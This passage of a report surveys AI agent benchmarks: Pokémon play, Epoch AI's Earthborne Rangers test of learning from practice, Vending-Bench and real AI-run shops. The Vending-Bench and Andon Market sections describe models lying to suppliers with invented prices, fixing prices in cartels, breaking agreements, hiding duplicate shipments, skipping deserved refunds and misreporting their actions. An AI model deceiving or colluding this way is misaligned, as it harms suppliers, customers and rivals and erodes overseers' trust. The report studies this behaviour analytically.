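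In Crystal, Fable 5 knew the general goals but failed to cross the first route in three attempts. Hu thinks this is because the model remembers Crystal less precisely than FireRed, but misunderstanding one piece of terrain could also explain it. Several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, had already finished Crystal with fuller harnesses. Fable 5's failure shows that its success in FireRed doesn't carry over reliably to other Pokémon games when it has only screenshots.

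Team Rocket Edition is a fan-made game with few, if any, guides that the model could have read. *The Brave Wanderer* reports that in 2,000 turns Fable 5 made as much progress as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. It wrote 80% more text per turn than in FireRed and described itself as "blocked" 905 times, up from 264. It learned the menus and battles, and after losing to another character it made a plan, trained and won the rematch.

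The model had much more trouble finding its way. At turn 456, it recognized a building in front of it as a Pokémon Center but walked past. More than 1,100 turns later, a character gave it a task to do there, but it went back to its base instead. It was still guessing where the building was when the run ended. Hu concludes that the model has trouble turning pictures into a map. Poor note-taking would explain this episode equally well, since the model had recognized the building but its final notes didn't include the building's location.

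The threefold difference is probably a rough upper estimate of how much the guides helped. Team Rocket Edition starts in a maze-like warehouse that is much harder to get around than FireRed's opening town, so some of the delay would have occurred even with a guide. The game also isn't completely new to the model, since it uses the same battle system as FireRed and some of the same locations, which the model remembered.

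Fujinuma and colleagues made a similar comparison with Tuxemon, a little-known game modelled on Pokémon. The models received a complete list of button presses that reached the first gym and tried to make it faster over 200 rounds, without seeing the screen. The best model saved 24.4% in Pokémon but only 5.9% in Tuxemon, where four of the eleven models never produced a working run. Fujinuma and colleagues take this as a sign that models know popular games from their training.

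But the starting runs were not equally good. The Pokémon run came from Opus 5, whose whole team was defeated twice, and the winning model made most of its gain by avoiding one of those defeats. The Tuxemon run followed a prepared script and may have contained fewer obvious mistakes. The four complete failures are stronger evidence than the difference in time saved, though they could also mean that Tuxemon is harder to play without seeing it.

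Hu has proposed a cleaner test in which the model plays FireRed with the towns and routes rearranged. The graphics, rules and battles would stay the same, but a model following a memorized route would go the wrong way.

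## Earthborne Rangers, learning a game by practice

Most of the Pokémon runs measured how far a model got the first time it played a game, so they are poor evidence of whether it would play better the second time. EBR-bench, which Epoch AI released in July 2026, has models play the same part of a little-known board game over and over. No model improved with practice when the benchmark was released, but several did by the end of the year.

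### Starting skill and improvement

Suppose one agent scores 9 points on both its first and tenth attempts at a game, while another improves from 4 to 12. A test with a single attempt would rank the first agent higher, even though the second learns more and ends up the better player. Learning from experience also matters outside games, because most people start a new job badly and improve, and some writers argue that research depends on the same ability. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) adds that if a model could pick up dangerous skills after its release, tests before the release might miss them.

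As in Pokémon, a model can learn only from its notes and from the history still in its context, the text available to it for each reply. In EBR-bench, the context normally fills up at 250,000 tokens, and a summary then replaces the older material. This step, called compaction, happens several times in each playthrough. At three compactions per playthrough, a model starting its tenth game would have been through 27 and would have little information about the first game beyond its notes.

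A model's score improves only if the model identifies something useful, records it, keeps the record accurate and uses it in a later game.

### How EBR-bench works

In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, deals with animals and obstacles, and completes missions. Epoch AI chose it because models are unlikely to have memorized it. The game also consists almost entirely of cards with text, so poor vision should matter much less than in Pokémon. The test covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play this part, and may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

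There are 21 objectives, including missions, rewards and certain events in the story. The model gets the rulebook, a way to look up cards, a map and, if it has trouble reading the map, a tool that finds routes. It plays 10 or 30 times in a row, and only the last fifth of the playthroughs count. Epoch AI tells the model this at the start and encourages it to take notes, so a sensible player would use the early games to experiment.

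In July, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, and all of them stayed far below the 20 objectives that an expert achieved. Epoch AI guessed that a beginner would score between 0 and 8, usually near the bottom of that range, and that the models' first games were better than those of many beginners. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also beat GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started at a higher level.

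### Fatigue and deck choice

The models' main tactical weakness was handling a mechanic called fatigue. Under this mechanic, an attack removes cards from the top of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore serves as the player's health, remaining time and supply of useful cards.

The expert lost about 0.6 cards to fatigue per round, which allowed about 15 rounds a day. Random play cost 3.5 cards per round and allowed 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards and got 7.7 rounds. The deck has 24 cards, and these figures fit a simple formula:

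rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

The 1 is presumably the card a player draws each round. Over five days, the expert would have about 75 rounds to complete objectives and the models about 39. The models tended to go straight for an objective while animals and obstacles kept draining the deck. The expert dealt with those threats first, using as few cards as possible.

Fatigue did not fall steadily over the 30 playthroughs, even though a player can count the lost cards after every round, which should have made this a good opportunity to learn. Gemini 3.1 Pro had very low fatigue in games 21 to 24, but only because it was ending each practice game as fast as it could to get to the scored games.

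The models also experimented very little with their decks. Before each playthrough, the player combines one of four backgrounds with one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck. Epoch AI thinks the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet every model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and at least one model used the same type in all of them. Newer models did not experiment more, and GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

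A run of 30 playthroughs includes 24 practice games, which is plenty of time to try several decks and then practise with the best one. Some repetition is still reasonable, since a player who changes decks every time may never learn to play any of them well.

### Playing with an expert's advice

Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. With it, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in ordinary runs of ten playthroughs. Epoch AI considered this gain modest, since the guide was close to an answer key. It suggested that bad notes were only part of the problem, because the models also played poorly with good ones.

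Epoch AI later noted in the report that a better guide had produced a larger improvement. According to the benchmark's main page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the new guide recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow for a high score. The first result therefore partly reflected the quality of the guide. The models could use instructions that were concrete enough, so their inability to write such instructions for themselves is a larger part of the explanation. However, following a list of steps is much easier than applying general advice to a new situation, so the second guide is a weaker test of whether a model understands the game.

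### How solid was the July result?

The expert baseline came from a single player looking back on a recent game. The model scores were also noisy because each model had only one to three runs, and Epoch AI thought GPT-5.2 might be about as good as GPT-5.5. The exact gap between models and people is therefore uncertain. These problems cast less doubt on the flat scores, since none of the three models showed a clear upward trend over 30 games.

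A more serious possibility is that a better harness would have let the models learn. In informal experiments, Epoch AI let them run code and also tried the programming harnesses Claude Code and Codex, but saw no significant improvement. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, thought the setup made learning harder than necessary. It found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded many irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. It suggested making agents reorganize their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction.

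Epoch AI declined both suggestions because it wanted to measure whether models would manage their notes without being told to. That choice is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave in an ordinary harness, but it makes a low score weaker evidence about what the same model could learn with more help.

In later experiments, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when its history was compacted at 250,000 tokens than when it could keep several times as much. That is nearly three objectives, about as much as the first strategy guide had added. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the shorter history. A longer history doesn't always help, perhaps because old details distract some models. The July tests used the shorter setting, which suited both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so the setting probably doesn't explain why those two failed to improve.

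### A better way to measure learning

At the end of July, Epoch AI began to measure learning directly. It compares a run of ten playthroughs with a separate run of only two, in which the model knows that it must score as high as possible immediately:

learning score = best of the last two games in a run of ten − best of two games in a run of two

A model that scores 12 in the long run and 7 in the short one has a learning score of 5. Each run's score is the best of two games. If Epoch AI instead compared the best of ten games in the long run with the best of two in the short one, the long run would look better through luck alone.

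When the auditors reviewed the benchmark, the learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. A negative score means a model did worse after practice, which could happen if it wrote down a mistake and kept relying on it, as Claude did in the Pokémon mansion. Giving models 18 playthroughs instead of 10 made little difference, and Epoch AI dropped the longer runs in September.

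Epoch AI also replaced its single expert with a group of human players. Between mid-July and mid-August, it recruited 15 people through the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out. Some already knew the game. Participants used a text interface much like the models' and were paid $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Each had ten playthroughs unless they chose to finish early. They earned a bonus for scoring at least 10, which Epoch AI labelled "better than AI", and a larger one for reaching 15. The best participant completed all 21 objectives. Because the 13 remaining players came from the creators' networks, they are not a representative sample, but they are a much better baseline than one expert's recollection.

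### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

Scores jumped in September, when GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to the summary of an October update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card let a player avoid much of the game's difficulty, including fatigue and the need to plan efficient routes. Earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it. The best human player had also found this strategy.

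Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this "a creative way to break our board game benchmark". Epoch AI accepted the approach as legitimate but banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model could discover one trick. The ban did not significantly change the scores of several other leading models that Epoch AI checked.

The ban makes sense, although a good player should find a dominant strategy. The perfect scores are also ambiguous evidence of learning, because a model might discover such a card by experimenting with it or might see its value by reading the card list before the first game. In the second case, it would play better from the start without having learned anything from practice.

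Epoch AI reports that even without the card, frontier models have averaged above the median human player since Astra's release and have occasionally matched the best.

### Models that improve with practice

In one of Epoch AI's experimental settings, by October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, while other frontier models gained two or three. Epoch AI found that more capable models took better notes.

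Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three models from late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Ou does not include Opus 5.5, presumably because its large gain appeared in only one setting. The July finding was accurate for the models Epoch AI tested then, but it no longer holds for the best models.

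The comparison with people is approximate. Epoch AI could not give the same person both a short run and a long one, so it subtracts each person's best score in the first two games from their best in the last two. People knew that their first games would not count, so they may have tried less hard to score, which would make their improvement look larger. Epoch AI reviewed the game records and found that they had made an earnest effort anyway. Participants who already knew the game had less left to learn, which would make the average human improvement look smaller. Any player who starts well also has less room to improve, because the maximum score is 21.

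Better note-taking is one possible cause of the models' gains. Developers could also have trained their models on similar games, or more generally on experimenting and keeping records. Epoch AI said in July that focused training would plausibly raise scores and that companies probably hadn't made it a priority. Training on card games would mainly improve a model's first playthrough, and the learning score subtracts that first result. The learning score would rise if a model were trained to keep good records, which might also help with other long tasks.

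### Other tests of learning in 2026

The day after Epoch AI published its July report, the Chinese company ByteDance posted a test with a much more optimistic result, *EdgeBench* (2026), on the research site for its Doubao AI models. Agents in *EdgeBench* work on each task for at least 12 hours, and sometimes more than 72, with feedback along the way. Their average scores rose along an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time. Among frontier models released since September 2025, learning speed on the test doubled about every three months.

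The two results are compatible. An agent that keeps working on the same task can often build on its earlier work, so its score can rise even if it hasn't become more skilled. Regular feedback on that work also makes it easier to see what helped. In Earthborne Rangers, every playthrough starts from the beginning, and only the player's knowledge carries over.

*Continual Learning Bench* (An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, 2026) isolates learning much as Epoch AI's learning score does. It runs each sequence of tasks once with memory and once without, then reports the difference. In tests with models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, keeping the earlier work in the context worked better than using products designed to manage an agent's memory. That fits Epoch AI's result for Fable 5, which did worse with a shortened history, but not its result for GPT-5.5, which did better.

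What an agent has learned may also stop being useful when its working conditions change. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gives agents new tools and specialist helpers over time. Agents with saved experience from earlier stages adapted inconsistently. Even without saved experience, some agents began to fail at tasks they had previously solved because the harness now offered more options. Epoch AI's game keeps the same rules and tools for all ten playthroughs, so it doesn't test this.

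### Why skill at ARC-AGI-3 did not carry over

Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3 and usually needed fewer actions than people, which ARC Prize takes as a sign that Astra needs little experience with a new game. But Ou does not list Astra among the models that improved substantially at Earthborne Rangers.

One reason may be that the two tests require different kinds of discovery. In ARC-AGI-3, the rules are hidden but deterministic, so an agent can press a key, see what changes and correct its theory at once. Understanding a level is usually harder than completing it. In Earthborne Rangers, the rulebook explains all the rules, and the hard part is judging which of many legal choices will lead to a good score. A weak deck may not lead to a low score until hours later, after hundreds of other decisions and good or bad luck with the cards. A few games may not be enough to tell which choice caused the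 low score.

Memory is the other likely reason. Astra did much worse at ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only its own notes. Earthborne Rangers depends much more on notes, because the notes have to stay useful across several playthroughs and many compactions. An agent can therefore work out a short game very well and still fail to apply what it learned to the next one.

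## Vending-Bench and Project Vend, running a small business

Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of simulated and real businesses, built Vending-Bench to test whether a model can keep running a simple business competently for months. Unlike Earthborne Rangers, where each playthrough starts from the same position, a business carries its earlier mistakes forward. If a shopkeeper spends too much on the wrong stock in January, the money is still missing in June. Vending-Bench is almost the opposite of ARC-AGI-3, because the individual jobs are easy and every model's training data contains plenty of text about buying and selling.

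### How the simulation works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each model $500 and a 12-slot vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders from them by email. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies using real information about the companies, and the goods reach the agent's storage a few days later. A second agent stands in for a human helper and does the physical jobs, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and each morning the agent learns what it has sold.

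GPT-4o also sets three figures for every product: a reference price, a normal level of daily sales, and a price elasticity, which determines how strongly customers react to the price. Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2.00, normal sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges 10% more, or $2.20, sales fall by about 15%, to 8.5 a day. If the drink costs $1.00 wholesale, the daily profit rises from $10.00 to $10.20. The simulation then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds some randomness. The agent doesn't see these figures, so it has to try different prices and track the results.

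### The breakdowns of 2025

The first version of Vending-Bench scored models by net worth, which is cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. All the other models finished below the human baseline of $844, and GPT-4o, at $335, ended with less than it started with. The comparison with the human baseline is rough because it came from one person who had never seen the task and got through only 67 simulated days in five hours, while Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average.

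The models' results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Sonnet's worst result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its most valuable run, it kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more cash than the initial $500.

Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, began to go wrong when the model mistakenly believed that its order had arrived. It told the second agent to fill the machine. That agent reported errors because the goods were still on the way, a problem that waiting would have solved.

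The model also wrongly thought the business would fail after ten days without sales. The business would fail only after ten days in a row of unpaid fees, and the model had enough money to pay the fee for more than seven months. The model searched for emergency contacts, wrote to an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure, and then announced that it was closing the business.

The simulation has no way to close the business, so the $2 fee kept coming out of the account. The model took this for theft and reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the harness sent its standard reminder to continue, the model replied that the business was dead, and later that it was physically impossible. By the end, its replies were empty. It still had $476 at the time of the collapse.

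Backlund and Petersson found that most failures began similarly. A supplier's email gave an expected arrival date, and the agent looked for the goods that morning, although they might not arrive until later that day. The models then reacted differently. In one run, o3-mini began typing the names of its tools instead of using them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, then accused the supplier of keeping its money and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on an old email, realized that the products had arrived, and began selling again.

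Each model could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, so limited memory is an obvious possible cause of the failures. However, Sonnet typically stopped selling 51 days after this space filled up, and across nine models there was almost no correlation between the date it filled up and the date sales stopped (0.17). GPT-4o mini also did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 30,000. These results are good evidence that models don't fail simply because their input keeps getting longer. They are weaker evidence against forgetting, because a model with a full memory loses some old information every day and may not need it until weeks later. The models had databases for notes, but Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day and never read any of these summaries.

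Misreading a delivery date is a small error, but the models could not recover from it, and this caused most of the harm. The same happened with Claude's mistaken notes in the Pokémon mansion.

### Vending-Bench 2 and the $63,000 estimate

Andon Labs replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2* in November 2025. The new version keeps the $500, the daily fee and the emails, but every run covers a full year unless the business goes bankrupt. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the terms of a deal. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can close, and unhappy customers can demand expensive refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so a model can no longer score well by accumulating unsold stock. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

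Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. The table shows how far the models have got:

| Model | Date of result | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | by June 2026 | $10,937 | 17.4% |
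| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $5,680 | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $9,619 | 15.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | 17.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | 24.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 | 22.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 | 14.7% |

After subtracting the initial $500, the estimate is about $171 of profit a day, compared with $41 for Astra. The $63,000 is a calculation, not a result that a person achieved, so Epoch AI goes a little too far in concluding that even the top models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance. Andon Labs wrote the simulation and knows how demand works in it, while a player has to find out by trial and error. The only person whose score Andon Labs published for the first version earned less than Sonnet. The estimate still suggests that the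 test is far from saturated.

The best score has risen by about $822 a month, according to Andon Labs. At that pace the leading model would reach $63,000 in 2031, but progress may not continue at a steady rate. ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, stayed below 2% for months and then rose to almost 100% in one summer.

The averages come from five or six runs per model, and Andon Labs gives error margins of about $1,100 to $2,100 for the five highest scores on the leaderboard. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.7 is far too small to be meaningful, but Astra's lead over both looks real. Andon Labs found that the most successful models kept working at a steady rate all year and got good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. The collapses of early 2025 are therefore no longer typical of the leading models, which differ mainly in how well they purchase stock.

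The balance excludes the cost of running the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists the cost of a simulated year as $810 for Astra, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs would reduce Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from about $1,090 to about $380.

### Why some newer models earned less

Fable 5 outperformed Opus 4.7 on most tests, including the business tasks in APEX-Agents, but it earned about half as much from the vending machine. That shortfall of more than $5,000 is too large to be chance. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, earned $5,422. Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, though the gap between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 could be chance because it is smaller than the margin of error on Opus 5's score.

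One possible reason is that better behaviour costs money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that the model joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors. But this can't explain Fable 5, which lied and colluded more than Opus 4.8 and still did badly. It also doesn't fit Astra, which earned the most money of any model and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

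Too much reasoning may have hurt Opus 4.8, which earned far more when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning setting from "Max" to "High". Anthropic also found that the model handled adversarial agents poorly, a serious weakness when some suppliers are trying to cheat. Neither finding seems to explain Fable 5's low scores, which stayed in the same range at every reasoning setting in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

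It is unclear what held Fable 5 back. Since the best models stand out by getting good prices, it most likely bargained or chose suppliers badly, and developers can improve a model's programming and mathematics without improving either skill. In the same month that Fable 5 fell behind on this benchmark, it took first place on Blueprint-Bench, which Andon Labs groups with its robot tests. Uneven abilities therefore don't always even out in the next model, and a company that replaces its AI shopkeeper with a newer version could lose money.

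### Competition between agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and make agreements, but they are scored individually. In late July 2026, Andon Labs reported on a contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, a figure some reports mistakenly give as its result in this contest.

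The agents bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. Sol promised the others that they would all sell out at a profit, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted in Reece (2026). When they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 and became the cheapest seller at the location.

TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke agreements 11 times, Sol twice and Kimi K3 once. Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not mention it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut its prices. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It falsely told suppliers that it had better offers, and it ignored customers who deserved refunds.

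Fable 5 had tried something similar in the spring. In its reasoning, it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could control that competitor's prices. In five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model that started a price-fixing agreement. Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished last. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and attempts at coordination made up more than twice as large a share of its emails.

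In Andon Labs' September results, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other, and none of them colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three models earned less than they had alone, as expected when they have to share customers.

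### What a profit score measures when lying pays

All three models lied to suppliers in September. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and the supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. On the sixth day, Opus 5.5 told a different supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. If the agent went on to sell ten sodas a day, the lie would save it about $1,250 by the end of the year, or 14% of Opus 5.5's average balance, though honest bargaining might have saved part of that.

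On another occasion, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's price list. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had not charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. These don't seem to be simple memory errors, because Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model when it wrote the email, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

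A high balance can therefore reflect good purchasing, a willingness to deceive, or both. Lying convincingly also takes some skill, since the model has to know the real prices, choose believable false ones and use them at the right moment. The score is a fair measure of how well a model pursues a goal in this market, but it is less useful for predicting how well the model would run a lawful business, where a supplier might ask to see an invoice or a customer might sue over a refund.

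It is unclear how much deceit adds to the scores. Astra's result shows that a model can earn the most without it, but Astra and GPT-6 Sol differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of deceit. A better experiment would run the same model twice, once with the usual instructions and once with a clear ban on deception. *AutoVend* (2026) similarly argues that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail in tests of this kind.

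The instructions probably encourage some of the misconduct. The prompt tells the agent that its main goal is to maximize profit and its bank balance, and that only the balance after one year will count. It doesn't tell the agent to lie, but an agent that pays every fair refund lowers its score and gets nothing in return.

Some models also identify the business as simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were part of the simulation. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's refusals may depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour, rather than how much harm it would do.

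Researchers disagree about what such behaviour predicts. Anthropic reported at launch that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. This finding and the vending result can both be right, because Anthropic's audits did not put the model in a year-long competition for money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the simulation does not prove that Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, responds to this kind of objection by saying nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a test from real work. If they can't, a model might treat real suppliers as part of a game.

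### Project Vend, a shop with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs began testing a real shop around the time of the first simulation. In the first phase, a modified version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet called Claudius ran a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes, heavy metal blocks that had become an office joke, for much less than they cost. Claudius also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. In its June 2025 review, Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" to run an office vending business, though it credited the model with quickly finding suppliers of unusual products. Anthropic expected most of the failures to be fixable, some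 through a better setup and others through more capable models.

The second phase went better. By December 2025 the project had expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London. Claudius now ran on newer models and had software for tracking customers. According to Anthropic, weeks with a loss had largely disappeared.

It isn't possible to tell which change caused the difference between the two phases, because the models, the tools and the number of locations all changed within the same few months. Anthropic kept altering the setup and says there was no clear boundary between the phases. Its chart also combines the profits from every location, so a good week in New York could hide a loss in San Francisco. To separate the causes, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools, or the new model in the old shop.

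The agent could still be fooled after it became profitable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* names legal problems and manipulation by customers as the main remaining obstacles. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded another of these vending agents to give away its entire stock, and the agent went bankrupt.

Andon Labs also placed machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the field, with total sales of more than $14,000. That figure is revenue, so it doesn't show whether the machines made money. The agents made the business decisions, and Andon Labs charged a fee for physical work such as restocking.

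### Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. This was much harder than running an office vending machine, which has regular customers and almost no rent.

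Luna decides what to sell, sets prices, deals with suppliers and hires the staff, who greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs' shops and cafés generally have a lead agent that acts as chief executive and other agents that handle purchasing, messages to customers and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made an offer.

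Luna managed to hire employees, but it made mistakes in scheduling them and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a boutique with tote bags, the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, contains more serious complaints. It says Luna lied about what it had done at the store, monitored its workers, and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so it is weaker evidence than the reporters' own visits.

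Less than two weeks after the opening, Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and they seem to have been right. By September, the shop was "losing money fast", and a reporter from the news site SFGATE found no customers there, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Given the losses, the reporter probably didn't just come at a quiet time, though one visit can't show how busy the shop usually is.

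Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a summary of a talk, reports that a Gemini model lost $6,000 there before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model.

These losses are only modest evidence against AI shopkeepers. Many new shops run by people also lose money in their first months, and there was no similar shop nearby with a human manager and the same $100,000 for comparison. The location may also be poor for this kind of business. The shop does show that an AI system can hire people and keep a shop open for months yet fail to find products that enough people want to buy.

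### Real and simulated failures

The Vending-Bench simulation leaves out much of what went wrong at Andon Market. Its vending machine costs $2 a day and needs no employees. Every product has a normal level of sales, so an agent that stocks popular drinks at sensible prices will find buyers. At Andon Market, Luna had to decide what kind of shop would attract people in one neighbourhood, while paying wages and rent. Mollick's attempt to have Fable 5.2 start a business stopped before this stage, so it doesn't show whether a newer model would choose better.

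In Vending-Bench, the models often gained by deceiving suppliers played by other language models, while in the office shops, human customers deceived the agent, often for fun. The second version of the simulation includes dishonest suppliers, but a fixed set of tricks is probably easier to resist than a group of colleagues who can keep inventing new ones. A good score in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model would have resisted Claudius's customers.

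Some weaknesses appear in both the simulated and the real businesses. Sonnet bought more stock in the 2025 simulation when it already had plenty in storage, and Luna ordered too many candles. Claudius's claim to be human resembles the simulated run that ended with a report to the FBI, because in both cases the model formed a false belief about its situation and acted on it. Both episodes date from the first half of 2025, and the published 2026 results contain nothing as extreme.

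Researchers can rerun a simulated shop many times with different models, which they can't do with a real one, but a model may realize that a simulation has no real consequences. Andon Labs now tries to combine the two by copying the state of a real business into a simulation, which it calls a "digital clone". With a detailed enough clone of Andon Market from April, researchers could test whether a newer model would have ordered fewer candles. They could test less reliably whether more people would have come into the shop, because the customers would be simulated too.

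## What the cases share and where they differ

The six cases differ in what the models had to work out for themselves, how long the work lasted and how it went wrong. The table gives the best results from soon after each test appeared and from the start of December 2026. OSWorld and its much longer successor have separate rows.

| Case | What was new to the model | Length | Main failures | Best at first | Best now | What narrowed the gap |
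|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | The rule of each puzzle | About two minutes for a person | False or incomplete rules | About 4% (March 2025) | 95.8% | Long reasoning, checking against examples, practice |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Controls, rules and goals | Up to 30 minutes per game | False model of the rules, memory | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100% | Newer models, better memory, perhaps practice |
| OSWorld | Combinations of familiar programs | About two minutes | Sight, little knowledge of the programs | 12.2% (April 2024) | 90.2% | Training in computer use, scripts |
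| OSWorld 2.0 | Long jobs with changing instructions | About 1.6 hours | Memory, no checking | 20.6% completed (June 2026) | 31% to 44% completed | Newer models; still open |
| Pokémon | Little, since guides exist for most games | Thousands of steps or more | Sight, memory, too little exploration | Did not leave the starting location | Finished FireRed from screenshots alone | Better sight and notes |
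| Earthborne Rangers | A little-known game with written rules | Two to four hours, ten times over | Too little exploration, poor notes | No improvement with practice (July 2026) | Three models improve substantially | Better notes; training unknown |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Customers' demand, dishonest suppliers | A simulated year | Poor judgment in buying | $5,478 (November 2025) | $15,515 | Steadier work, better prices; still open |

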